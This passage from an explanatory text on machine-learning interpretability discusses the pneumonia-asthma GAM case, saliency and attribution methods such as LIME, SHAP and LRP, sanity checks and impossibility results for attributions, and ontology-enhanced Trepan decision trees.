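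The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. One was a rule learner, which Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) describe in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. It searched the records for rules that sorted patients into low and high risk. One rule classified patients as high risk if their systolic blood pressure was below 60.

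On one of the project's datasets, the rule learner also linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

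The project's most accurate models were neural networks, and the researchers were considering a clinical trial. They assumed the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. For instance, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. The team therefore chose logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see the weight for asthma and change it.

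The choice reduced accuracy only slightly on these patients. Cooper and colleagues compared eight models by the percentage of patients predicted to survive who had actually died, and the results were all within one percentage point of each other.

### One curve for each feature

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same data with a generalized additive model (GAM). A GAM gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. They also included terms for some pairs of features, since age, for example, affects the risk differently in patients with and without cancer. If p is a patient's probability of dying, the model is:

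log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of death, which serves as a risk score. On the right, β₀ is a baseline. The first sum has a term for each of the 46 features, and the second has a term for each of 10 feature pairs that the training procedure selected from the 1,035 possible pairs. In logistic regression each fⱼ has to be a straight line, but in a GAM it can bend or jump.

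A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% chance of dying. The age curve adds about 0.35 for an 86-year-old. If this patient's other terms add up to zero, the total is −1.85, which corresponds to about a 14% chance of dying.

The graph labeled "asthma" shows how the model treats asthma on its own. It has only two values, for no and yes, and the value for yes is below zero, so asthma lowers the risk score. A reader also needs to check whether asthma appears in any of the pairs. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) fitted a new GAM to these patients and found that asthma reduced the odds of death by 20%. That lowers the risk score by about 0.22, which would reduce the 86-year-old's chance of dying from 14% to 11%.

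Caruana and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | AUC on the pneumonia data | Readable in full? |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | Yes |
| Random forest | 0.846 | No |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | No |
| GAM | 0.854 | Yes |
| GAM with pairs | 0.858 | Yes |

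The differences are small, but the readable GAMs did at least as well as the two methods that combine many small models into one that nobody can follow. The comparison leaves out neural networks, but AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk about this work, describes the new model as equal to the best networks from the 1990s.

None of these scores could have revealed the danger. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so the asthma term helped the model predict which of them would die. A model that predicted the risk asthma patients would face at home would probably have scored slightly worse.

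### True to the model and true to the world

The graphs are a faithful explanation because they are the model. They show exactly how asthma changes the prediction, but they don't show whether asthma protects people, and a reader who concludes from them that it does will be wrong.

None of the model's 46 features recorded whether a patient went to intensive care or how soon treatment began, so even a complete mechanistic explanation of the model could not have included the reason for the pattern. People who knew how hospitals treat asthma had to supply it.

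Cooper and colleagues recognized that, because their data covered only people in hospital, they had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of dying there would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption failed for the asthma patients. A trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home would have produced the ideal data, but it would have been unethical.

The intensive care explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* reports on people with severe sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Within 28 days, 21.6% of those with stable asthma had died, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. All the patients were critically ill, so better access to intensive care is unlikely to explain the whole gap. This is weak evidence, because the illness was different and only 125 patients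 had stable asthma.

Another possibility is that doctors admitted asthma patients with milder pneumonia than other people. In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) show how admission to hospital can reverse a pattern. They simulated patients whose risk of kidney disease rose with age. Old age and kidney disease both made people more likely to be in hospital, and the model's data came only from hospital patients. A young patient there was quite likely to have kidney disease, while an old one could have been there for many other reasons. The model therefore learned that the risk fell with age, which was true of hospital patients, although the risk rose with age for everyone else.

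In the same simulation, the strongest predictor of kidney disease was an insulin prescription, which had no effect on the disease. Diabetes caused both, but the model had no data on diabetes. Someone who took the explanation as medical advice might stop patients' insulin, which would not protect their kidneys and would probably make them more ill. Carriero and colleagues used a post hoc explanation here, but they argue that fully transparent models carry the same risk, and the asthma graph is a real example.

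Researchers often make this mistake. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME, two popular methods of feature attribution. They judged that 42% of the papers presented explanations of a model as findings about the data behind it. Some treated a positive score as evidence that a feature had a positive effect on the outcome, and others advised policymakers to act on the features with the highest scores. Another 15% used ambiguous wording. Based on the survey's figures, about 44% of the papers in leading journals made the mistake, compared with 37% of the others.

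Carriero and colleagues regard such explanations as good descriptions of patterns in the data, as long as nobody reads them as causes. Ragodos and colleagues found them unreliable even as descriptions. They simulated loan decisions with a known formula and trained a neural network that classified 86% of the test applicants correctly. Being married slightly improved an applicant's chances under the formula, but SHAP gave marriage a negative score for one married applicant. It gave the highest positive score to the late-payments feature. This applicant had no late payments, which did improve their chances, but a reader who took the score as a general fact would conclude that late payments help people get loans.

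### Changing the asthma term

The asthma pattern is easy to repair once someone has recognized it. Caruana and colleagues suggest setting the model's asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, consulted a physician and set the term to zero with an editing tool they had built. They called the edit conservative because asthma patients may well deserve a score above zero, and they said further experiments were needed.

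The model cannot provide the correct number, since it has no data on asthma patients treated at home. The number also depends on why the pattern arose. The true risk at home could be far above average if intensive care accounts for the whole pattern, or closer to average if doctors admitted milder cases.

Even so, this case is a strong argument for shallow explanations. A doctor with no training in machine learning could see from one graph that following the model would be dangerous. An account of how a neural network processed the asthma feature would have added little. The GAM also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, two patterns that the 1990s project had missed. In the analysis by Lengerich and colleagues, chest pain reduced the odds of death by more than 30%, a larger effect than asthma had.

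The method works only if somebody notices the problem. Asthma was easy to notice because few people would expect a lung disease to protect against pneumonia, but the other patterns are harder to judge. Caruana and colleagues suspected that patients with chest pain also received earlier or more aggressive care. But Cooper and colleagues use the label "pleuritic chest pain" for what seems to be the same feature. Pneumonia itself can cause this sharp pain on breathing, so a doctor who read that label might think of a different explanation. The age curve has a small jump at 67, which Caruana and colleagues thought might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and another at 86, which might reflect how doctors treat the very old or be an artifact of the model.

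People who agree about a pattern may still disagree about what to do with it. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to use the editing tool on a model of loan repayment. The model gave a lower score to applicants with almost no debt than to those with a little more. Five of the seven thought this made sense, since people who have never borrowed may be worse at repaying on time. Two of those five raised the score anyway, one because they thought people should not be penalized for having no debt. A third kept the pattern, and a fourth wanted to ask finance experts first.

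Other features can also carry the same signal after the asthma term is set to zero. A patient with both asthma and chronic lung disease still gets the reduction for lung disease. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining could be worse. Caruana and colleagues warn that retraining without a feature changes the remaining curves, so wheezing and chronic lung disease might take over part of the asthma signal. The model would still underestimate the risk for many asthma patients, but doctors would have no asthma graph in which to notice the problem.

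The simulation by Carriero and colleagues shows how a model can rely on one feature in place of another. Smoking caused kidney disease by raising blood pressure, but the model relied mostly on blood pressure and gave smoking the least importance of its four features. Wang and colleagues' tool helps somewhat with this by showing which other features are unusually common among the patients an edit affects. When they raised the predicted risk for patients over 100, the tool showed that most of the affected patients were women.

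Lengerich and colleagues have automated part of the search for suspicious patterns, with a method that looks for sudden jumps in a GAM's curves and for places where the risk peaks and then falls as a measurement gets worse. They applied it to intensive care records that included treatments, so they could check possible reasons for the patterns. High creatinine in the blood is a sign of failing kidneys, but the risk of death was highest at moderately raised levels (3 to 5 mg/dL) and fell above that. The records showed that doctors used a form of continuous dialysis much more often once creatinine reached 3, and more again at 6. This is better evidence for a treatment effect than anyone has for asthma in the pneumonia data, although Lengerich and colleagues say that proving the cause would take prospective studies. Their search for peaks could not have found the asthma pattern, because a feature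 with only two values has no curve to examine, so a person would still have to notice that the effect ran in the wrong direction.

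## Image classifiers explained by highlighting the input

A doctor could spot the asthma problem on a graph because asthma was one of the model's features. An image classifier, which assigns labels such as "horse" or "wolf" to pictures, instead takes as input the brightness and colour of thousands of pixels, and a separate curve for each pixel would be useless to a reader. Researchers therefore usually explain the classifier's decisions by highlighting the parts of the picture that most influenced them, often with a coloured overlay called a heat map or saliency map. These explanations are shallow, but they have revealed faults that did not show up in accuracy scores.

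### How LIME explains one picture

LIME builds a small surrogate model for one decision at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier, since it needs only the classifier's outputs. For a picture, it works as follows:

1. Divide the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
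3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the output, such as the probability of "wolf".
4. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
5. Pick a few patches and fit a weighted sum that predicts the output from which of them are visible.

The user then sees the patches with positive weights. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimizes

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

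where f is the classifier, x is the picture and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In the version for pictures, Ω rules out any g that uses more than a fixed number of patches. L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Each z is an altered copy, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which patches are still visible. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) shrinks as the copy's distance D from the original grows, and σ sets how fast.

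Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that LIME cannot explain some classifier behaviour. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", no choice of patches can explain the label, because every patch is sepia. LIME's weighted sum may also fit badly if the classifier's behaviour is complicated even on slightly altered copies of the picture. LIME can measure the fit on those copies, and the researchers suggested showing the result to the user.

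### Shapley values and two rules with one explanation

SHAP, the other popular method, is based on Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint project among its members. The method adds the features one by one and records how much each changes the output when it arrives. That amount can depend on which features are already there, so the method averages over every possible order. With n features, the share of feature i is

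φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have a baseline value, such as zero. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Two invented horse detectors use the same two inputs. Input x₁ is 1 if the picture shows a horse, and x₂ is 1 if it has a certain photographer's tag in the corner. One detector multiplies the inputs and the other averages them.

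| The picture contains | x₁ × x₂ | ½(x₁ + x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Horse only | 0 | ½ |
| Tag only | 0 | ½ |
| Horse and tag | 1 | 1 |

When a picture has both inputs, each detector outputs 1. In the multiplying detector, the first input added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each input averages ½ over the two orders. In the averaging detector, each input contributes ½ in either order. With a baseline of zero, each input therefore has a Shapley value of ½ in both detectors. But cropping out the tag lowers the multiplying detector's score to 0 and the averaging detector's only to ½. A reader who has only the Shapley values can't tell which will happen.

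LIME does somewhat better here. If it tries all four combinations and counts them equally, it fits the averaging detector perfectly, with weights of ½ and ½. Its best fit to the multiplying detector has weights of ⅓ and ⅓, which predicts ⅔ instead of 1 for the full picture, and ⅓ instead of 0 when one input is missing. A user who saw the poor fit would know something was wrong. However, the more LIME concentrates on copies close to the original, the closer these weights get to ½ and the smaller the measured error becomes.

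### Wolves in the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME with a deliberately bad classifier. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 pictures, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other pictures, it answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right. In the other two, the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations for the same ten pictures, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow or the background.

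An underlying principle of this classifier is that snow means wolf, so a shallow explanation can convey a principle, at least when one visible thing in the picture decides the classification and the reader can recognize it. The students also used their own knowledge, since the highlighted patches don't show that snow is not part of a wolf. The experiment was small and had no comparison group that looked at the ten pictures twice without explanations, so some students might have worked out the pattern just by looking again.

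In another of their experiments, people with no training in machine learning helped improve a text classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The classifier was right 94% of the time on test messages from the same source, but only 57.3% of the time on religious texts from elsewhere. It relied on words such as "Posting", which had nothing to do with religion but appeared almost exclusively in the atheist messages. Online workers looked at LIME's explanations for ten messages and marked words for the researchers to delete before retraining the classifier. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes in total for each sequence of workers, the classifiers did much better on the outside texts. They improved more when an algorithm chose messages that together covered the most important words than when the messages were chosen at random.

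Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2020), in *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*, call heat maps superficial "hints" that are useful for debugging, mainly to people with the right background, and do not count them as real explanations. The wolf experiment fits that description well. But the online workers also debugged a classifier, which is some evidence against this sceptical view. Perhaps they succeeded because a highlighted word is easier to interpret than a highlighted patch.

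### The photographer's tag

Nobody had planted the fault in the horse classifier. PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) examined two such classifiers, a neural network and an older design called a Fisher vector classifier, which summarizes small local patterns in a picture and computes a weighted sum. The two found horses almost equally well, with an average precision of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

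The researchers made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method starts from the model's output score and passes it backward, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. If unit j in one layer has relevance Rⱼ, each unit i in the layer below receives a share in proportion to its contribution zᵢⱼ:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ ) × Rⱼ

The total stays the same throughout, so the scores of the pixels add up to the output.

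The network's heat maps were brightest on the horse, while the Fisher vector classifier's were brightest in the bottom left corner, where the researchers found a small copyright tag. The same corner stood out when they averaged the heat maps of many horse pictures. Averaged heat maps also showed that the classifier identified boats mostly by the water beneath them.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) followed this up in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, whose title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's reactions. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, and these came from a single online collection of horse photographs. When the researchers edited the tag out of one of them, the classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the network's answer hardly changed. When they added the tag to a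 picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

The edits are stronger evidence than the heat maps. A bright corner on a heat map is compatible with either of the two invented detectors, the one that needs the tag or the one that merely benefits from it. Adding the tag to the Ferrari picture showed that the tag could produce the answer "horse" without a horse in the picture. As in the asthma case, test scores could not have revealed the problem, because the test pictures contained the tag too.

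### Grouping heat maps across a dataset

Looking at heat maps one at a time is slow, and people may miss patterns they don't expect. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heat maps of a whole class into groups:

1. Make an LRP heat map for every picture in the class.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size, such as 20 × 20 squares.
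3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, and use the links to divide the maps into clusters.
4. Check how cleanly the clusters separate. The method computes a series of numbers, called eigenvalues, from the network of links. If the first four are close to zero and the fifth is clearly larger, there are probably four distinct groups.
5. Show the clusters to a person.

SpRAy grouped the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures into four clusters. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider. In another, it relied on wooden hurdles and other signs of a riding competition. The other two clusters contained pictures with the tag, upright in one and wide in the other.

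Researchers already knew about the tag, so this was a check that SpRAy could find it unprompted. Its new discovery was a flaw in the neural network, which had seemed the sounder of the two classifiers. The network accepts only square pictures, so the software pads the others by repeating their border pixels. For aeroplanes, this usually added strips of plain blue sky. SpRAy revealed a group of aeroplane pictures that the network recognized partly by these strips, and changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had not noticed this when they previously looked through heat maps for all 20 classes.

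Aggregation makes a shallow method deeper, in the sense that people can use it to answer more what-if questions. A cluster of heat maps suggests a generalization about many photographs instead of one, such as that the classifier will probably find a horse wherever the tag appears in that corner. But the explanation is still in terms of the input. It doesn't include the steps by which the classifier detects the tag or any reason why a tag should or shouldn't count. A person has to look at the cluster, recognize what its members share and decide whether that feature is a legitimate basis for classification.

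The clusters also depend on where the relevance falls, which is presumably why one rule about the tag produced two clusters. If the photographer had put the tag in a different place on each picture, the maps might not have formed a cluster.

### What the model found in the highlighted place

A heat map shows which parts of an image a model relied on, but not what the model detected there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. The heat maps for three faces of very different ages all highlight the eyes, but the network responded to large irises and round eyes in the youngest face and to wrinkles and pronounced tear sacs in the oldest.

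Their method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), shows this difference by running LRP through one part of the network at a time. Each layer of an image network contains many channels, each responding to some kind of pattern. CRP blocks the backward flow of relevance through all but one channel in a layer, which produces a heat map for that channel alone. It then searches a collection of pictures for those in which the same channel contributed most to the answer. A person works out what these pictures have in common.

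For a picture of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an ordinary heat map highlighted the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. CRP separated the evidence into channels that the researchers called "red spot", "black eyes" and "dots". The dotted texture on the body mattered most, which someone who saw only the ordinary map would probably not have guessed. CRP can also trace a channel back to earlier ones. In another network, it showed that a channel for "animal on branch" drew on channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

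This explanation is partly mechanistic. Achtibat and colleagues also switched off channels that had picked up accidental features of the training pictures, to see what changed. But people choose the channels' names, so a channel called "black eyes" might respond to any small dark circle. The researchers describe their own names as based on a "subjective understanding" of the examples.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) automates more of the interpretation. It takes the example pictures for each component of a network and passes them to CLIP, a separate model trained on pictures with captions. CLIP turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, with similar meanings close together. Engineers can then compare thousands of components by meaning without looking through every set of examples, and use CRP to find which of them mattered for a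 particular answer. CLIP's own mistakes can introduce errors into the explanation, however, and a person still has to judge whether the network is using sensible evidence. If such a tool labelled a component "copyright tag", for example, someone would still have to know that a copyright tag is not a feature of horses.

### Heat maps of networks that have learned nothing

All of this assumes that a heat map reflects what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested that assumption in two ways.

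One test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and continuing until none of the learned weights remain. If a heat map explains the trained network, it should change considerably as this happens. The other test shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a new network on them. This network can only memorize the answers, so its heat maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

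The plain gradient and GradCAM passed because they were sensitive to both kinds of damage. The plain gradient measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same maps no matter how many layers the researchers randomized. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using any model.

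Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline picture to the real one, gave a mixed result. The pattern of positive and negative scores changed almost completely as soon as the top layers were randomized, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the map after several blocks of layers were random. A person judging by eye could easily have mistaken the map of a partly randomized network for a good explanation.

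The tests also have weaknesses. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that their results depend on the task. The paper used pictures built to contain two objects, only one of which determined the label, so a good heat map should highlight that object and ignore the other. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed the modified tests on these pictures, so the tests gave no reason to prefer either. One possible reason the results differed from those of the original tests is that even an untrained network's map may highlight an object when it is the only prominent one in the picture.

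Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new classifier designed to be easier to interpret, and took the low similarity between maps before and after randomizing the model's weights as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model uses. Low similarity is not enough to support that conclusion. A map that changes when the weights change depends on the model in some way, but it can still highlight the wrong region. The horse findings have stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the pictures and observed what the classifier did.

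### What an attribution cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general limit. Their theorem concerns methods with two properties, both of which SHAP and integrated gradients have:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output on the baseline.
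- Linearity: if the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

The theorem also makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary in an interval around its present value and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the reader is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models is flexible enough to include models that behave in either of two ways near the input and follow simple lines made of straight segments elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption.

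Suppose a reader wants to know whether the output rises or falls as one feature increases slightly. Let specificity be the chance of answering "rises" when it does rise, and sensitivity the chance of answering "falls" when it falls, each for the least favourable model. According to the theorem, anyone who relies only on the attribution has

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the model and tosses a coin achieves ½ and ½, which is already as good as the theorem allows.

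A model with a single feature shows why. Let the feature's baseline be 0 and its actual value 1. Completeness requires the score to equal f(1) − f(0), regardless of the model's output at other feature values. As the feature increases from 0 to 1, one model's output might rise steadily from 0 to 1 and keep rising beyond that point. Another's might rise from 0 to 2 halfway, then fall to 1 and keep falling. Both models give the feature a score of 1, but increasing it slightly from its actual value raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The proof extends this idea by keeping the model fixed near the input and changing it farther away until the score takes any desired value.

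A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and checked the attributions against the networks' behaviour. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. LIME and methods based on the plain gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image tests treated each pixel as a feature and changed it slightly. The effect of such a change is much harder to determine than whether a patch of snow matters, so these tests don't overturn the wolf result.

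The theorem leaves several options open. Attributions are reliable if the model is linear, and the gradient correctly shows the effect of a small enough change. The theorem as stated doesn't cover LRP, whose scores add up to the output itself rather than to a difference from a baseline, but that doesn't show LRP is any safer. A reader can also run the model many times with different values. In one calculation, for a model whose output could not change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect whether a group of ten pixels affected the output, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. A new method can avoid the theorem only by dropping one of the two properties or by using extra knowledge about the model or its training.

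People do draw conclusions that the theorem shows are unjustified. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. The conclusion may have been correct, but the values did not establish it. The business papers went further by presenting SHAP scores as facts about the world rather than about the model. Professional researchers made both kinds of inference, so expertise is not much protection against them.

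### Heat maps as idealized models

Some critics conclude that post hoc methods offer only rationalizations. LIME's weighted sum computes something quite different from the neural network it stands for and sometimes gives different answers. Defenders who draw on the philosophy of science accept both points but argue that the same is true of many good scientific models. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as if they never attracted one another, but students who learn it still come to understand how pressure, volume and temperature are related.

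Such deliberate falsehoods, called idealizations, can help in three ways, all of which apply to LIME according to the defence. They can make a model simple enough to follow, like LIME's weighted sum. They can show which factors make little difference, as when the gas law sets the attraction between molecules to zero or LIME greys out unimportant patches. They can also remove real influences to bring out a particular pattern. One model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, to highlight the long-term benefit of returning favours. LIME similarly ignores large changes to the input, because people often want to know about small ones.

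The horse case supports this defence. The heat map left out nearly everything the Fisher vector classifier computed and gave the horse little weight. It highlighted the tag, and the guess that the tag mattered led to a correct prediction about the Ferrari. A full account of the computation would have been more accurate, but it would have made the tag harder to find.

The two invented detectors are a harder test. Shapley values of ½ and ½ are also a simplification, but they leave out whether the horse and the tag work together, which determines what happens when the tag is gone. This omission is harmless for the averaging detector but hides the most important fact about the multiplying detector. Scientists can use the gas law safely because they know roughly when it fails, such as at very high pressure, and have better equations for those conditions. The Shapley values come with no such information.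 LIME's measure of fit provides some of it, if the user sees it and the method has tried enough copies of the image with something missing.

According to the defence, nothing in principle stops post hoc methods from giving real understanding, although current methods often lack good support, and LIME and SHAP can give different results about which features mattered for the same decision. Anyone can settle the question for the two detectors by running each on a picture of a horse without the tag. A picture divided into 50 patches has about a quadrillion combinations of visible and hidden patches, so somebody has to choose which to try.

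## Trepan Reloaded: adding an ontology to a tree extracted from a neural network

LIME fits a new surrogate to every decision, whereas Trepan, an algorithm from the 1990s, extracts a decision tree as a surrogate for a whole neural network. About 25 years later, Trepan Reloaded added an ontology, which is written knowledge of the domain, and reported that people found the new trees easier to use. This doesn't establish that people understood the network any better.

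### Growing a tree by querying a network

A decision tree is a flow chart of questions. A loan tree might start with the applicant's income, go on to debts, and end in "approve" or "refuse". Ordinary algorithms grow a tree from a fixed set of examples. Each question divides the examples into smaller groups, so the choice of questions near the bottom depends on very few of them. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, got around this shortage by using the network to label as many invented examples as they needed. Trepan works as follows:

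1. Run the network on its training examples and record its answers. The tree should reproduce these answers even where they are wrong.
2. Find the branch where another question could most improve the imitation.
3. Invent more examples that belong in that branch, by drawing random values for each feature that fit the answers so far, and run the network on them.
4. Choose the question that best separates the network's answers. Trepan also allows combined questions, such as whether at least two of three conditions hold.
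5. Stop dividing a branch once nearly all its examples get the same answer, and stop altogether when the tree reaches a size limit.

In step 2, the priority of a branch n is

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach is the share of examples that arrive at the branch and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A branch with 40% of the examples and 90% agreement scores 0.04. One with 10% of the examples and 50% agreement scores 0.05, so Trepan works on it first. Fidelity in this sense covers only outputs, so it is narrower than faithfulness.

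Craven and Shavlik compared Trepan's trees with trees that a standard algorithm, C4.5, had learned directly from the data.

| Dataset | Network's accuracy | Trepan's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | Trepan's agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
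| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

Trepan's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four datasets and had fewer questions. For protein-coding DNA, Trepan's trees had 10 questions on average, compared with 155 for C4.5's. Craven and Shavlik used tree size as a stand-in for how easy a tree was to understand.

### Preferring general concepts

Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, thought that the choice of features would matter too, and hypothesized that people find a tree easier to understand when its questions use more general concepts. Their version of the algorithm, Trepan Reloaded, takes these concepts from an ontology, a formal list of a field's concepts and the relations between them. Confalonieri and Guizzardi, in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explanations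 for Neuro-symbolic AI*, give the example of a university, where every professor is a researcher with a tenured position and every researcher is a person with a PhD.

To choose a question, Confalonieri and colleagues start from information gain, a measure of how well a feature X sorts a set of examples S:

IG(X, S) = H(S) − Σ (|Sⱼ| / |S|) × H(Sⱼ)

H is entropy, which measures how mixed the network's answers are. It is 0 if they are all the same and 1 if half are approvals and half are refusals. The Sⱼ are the groups that the question produces, so the gain is high when each group contains mostly one answer. Trepan Reloaded then reduces the gain for specific concepts:

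IG′(X, S) = (1 − IC(X)) × IG(X, S)

IC(X) = 1 − log(number of concepts under X) / log(number of concepts in the ontology)

IC stands for information content. A small excerpt from a loan ontology contains 13 concepts, among them gender, with male and female under it. Suppose we add "married", with nothing under it, to make 14. The count for each concept includes the concept itself and an empty concept that nothing satisfies, so gender has four and married has two. With invented figures for the gain, the scores are:

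| Feature | Information gain | 1 − IC | Adjusted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.026 |
| Gender | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.032 |

With the ontology, the algorithm tests the applicant's gender where it would otherwise test whether the applicant is married, although marital status better predicts the network's answers. In one pair of published loan trees, Trepan Reloaded similarly used gender first because it was more general in the ontology than being married or self-employed.

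The formula also gives an adjusted gain of zero to any feature missing from the ontology. The loan ontology had no concepts for credit history or education, so Trepan Reloaded could not split on either.

### What people did with the trees

Confalonieri and colleagues used two public datasets, one on heart disease and one on loans, with a neural network for each. From each network, they extracted small, medium and large trees with and without an ontology, twelve in all. The ontology reduced the trees' average agreement with the network from 92.75% to 92.64% on loans and from 89.25% to 88.17% on heart disease.

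The researchers recruited 63 volunteers among students, friends and acquaintances. Of these, 34 saw the loan trees and 29 saw the heart trees, without knowing which trees had been built using an ontology. In the classification task, the volunteers used a tree to decide a case. In the inspection task, they judged, for example, whether education affected a man's eligibility for a loan. In a third task, which the researchers called empowerment, the volunteers had to find an action that would change an unfavourable decision.

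| Task and measure | Without ontology | With ontology |
|---|---|---|
| Classification: correct | 87% | 94% |
| Classification: time | 43 s | 24 s |
| Classification: ease of understanding, out of 5 | 4.06 | 4.50 |
| Inspection: correct | 78% | 90% |
| Inspection: time | 28 s | 21 s |
| Inspection: ease of understanding, out of 5 | 3.83 | 4.20 |
| Empowerment: correct | 49% | 67% |
| Empowerment: time | 117 s | 58 s |

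People were also more confident with the ontology trees and generally preferred them when they saw the two kinds side by side. The advantage remained after the researchers accounted for the trees' complexity. This is good evidence that the ontology trees were easier to use, at least for a well-educated group where 28 people had a PhD and 47 already knew something about decision trees. Because the ontology also removed some features altogether, the results are weaker evidence that general concepts were the reason.

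In this study, an answer was correct if it matched the tree. Nobody compared the participants' answers with the network's. But if people's reading errors were unrelated to the tree's own errors and equally common in both domains, someone with an ordinary loan tree would predict the network's decision roughly 82% of the time, and someone with an ontology tree roughly 88%. For heart disease, the figures would be about 79% and 84%. These estimates support the claim in *TREPAN Reloaded* (Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues, 2020), an earlier report on the project, that a small loss of fidelity is "well worth it".

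The estimate doesn't apply to the empowerment task. An action that was right according to the tree might not have changed the network's decision. If the network did use credit history, a rejected applicant could not learn from the ontology tree that improving their credit history would help.

### Knowledge that the network may not use

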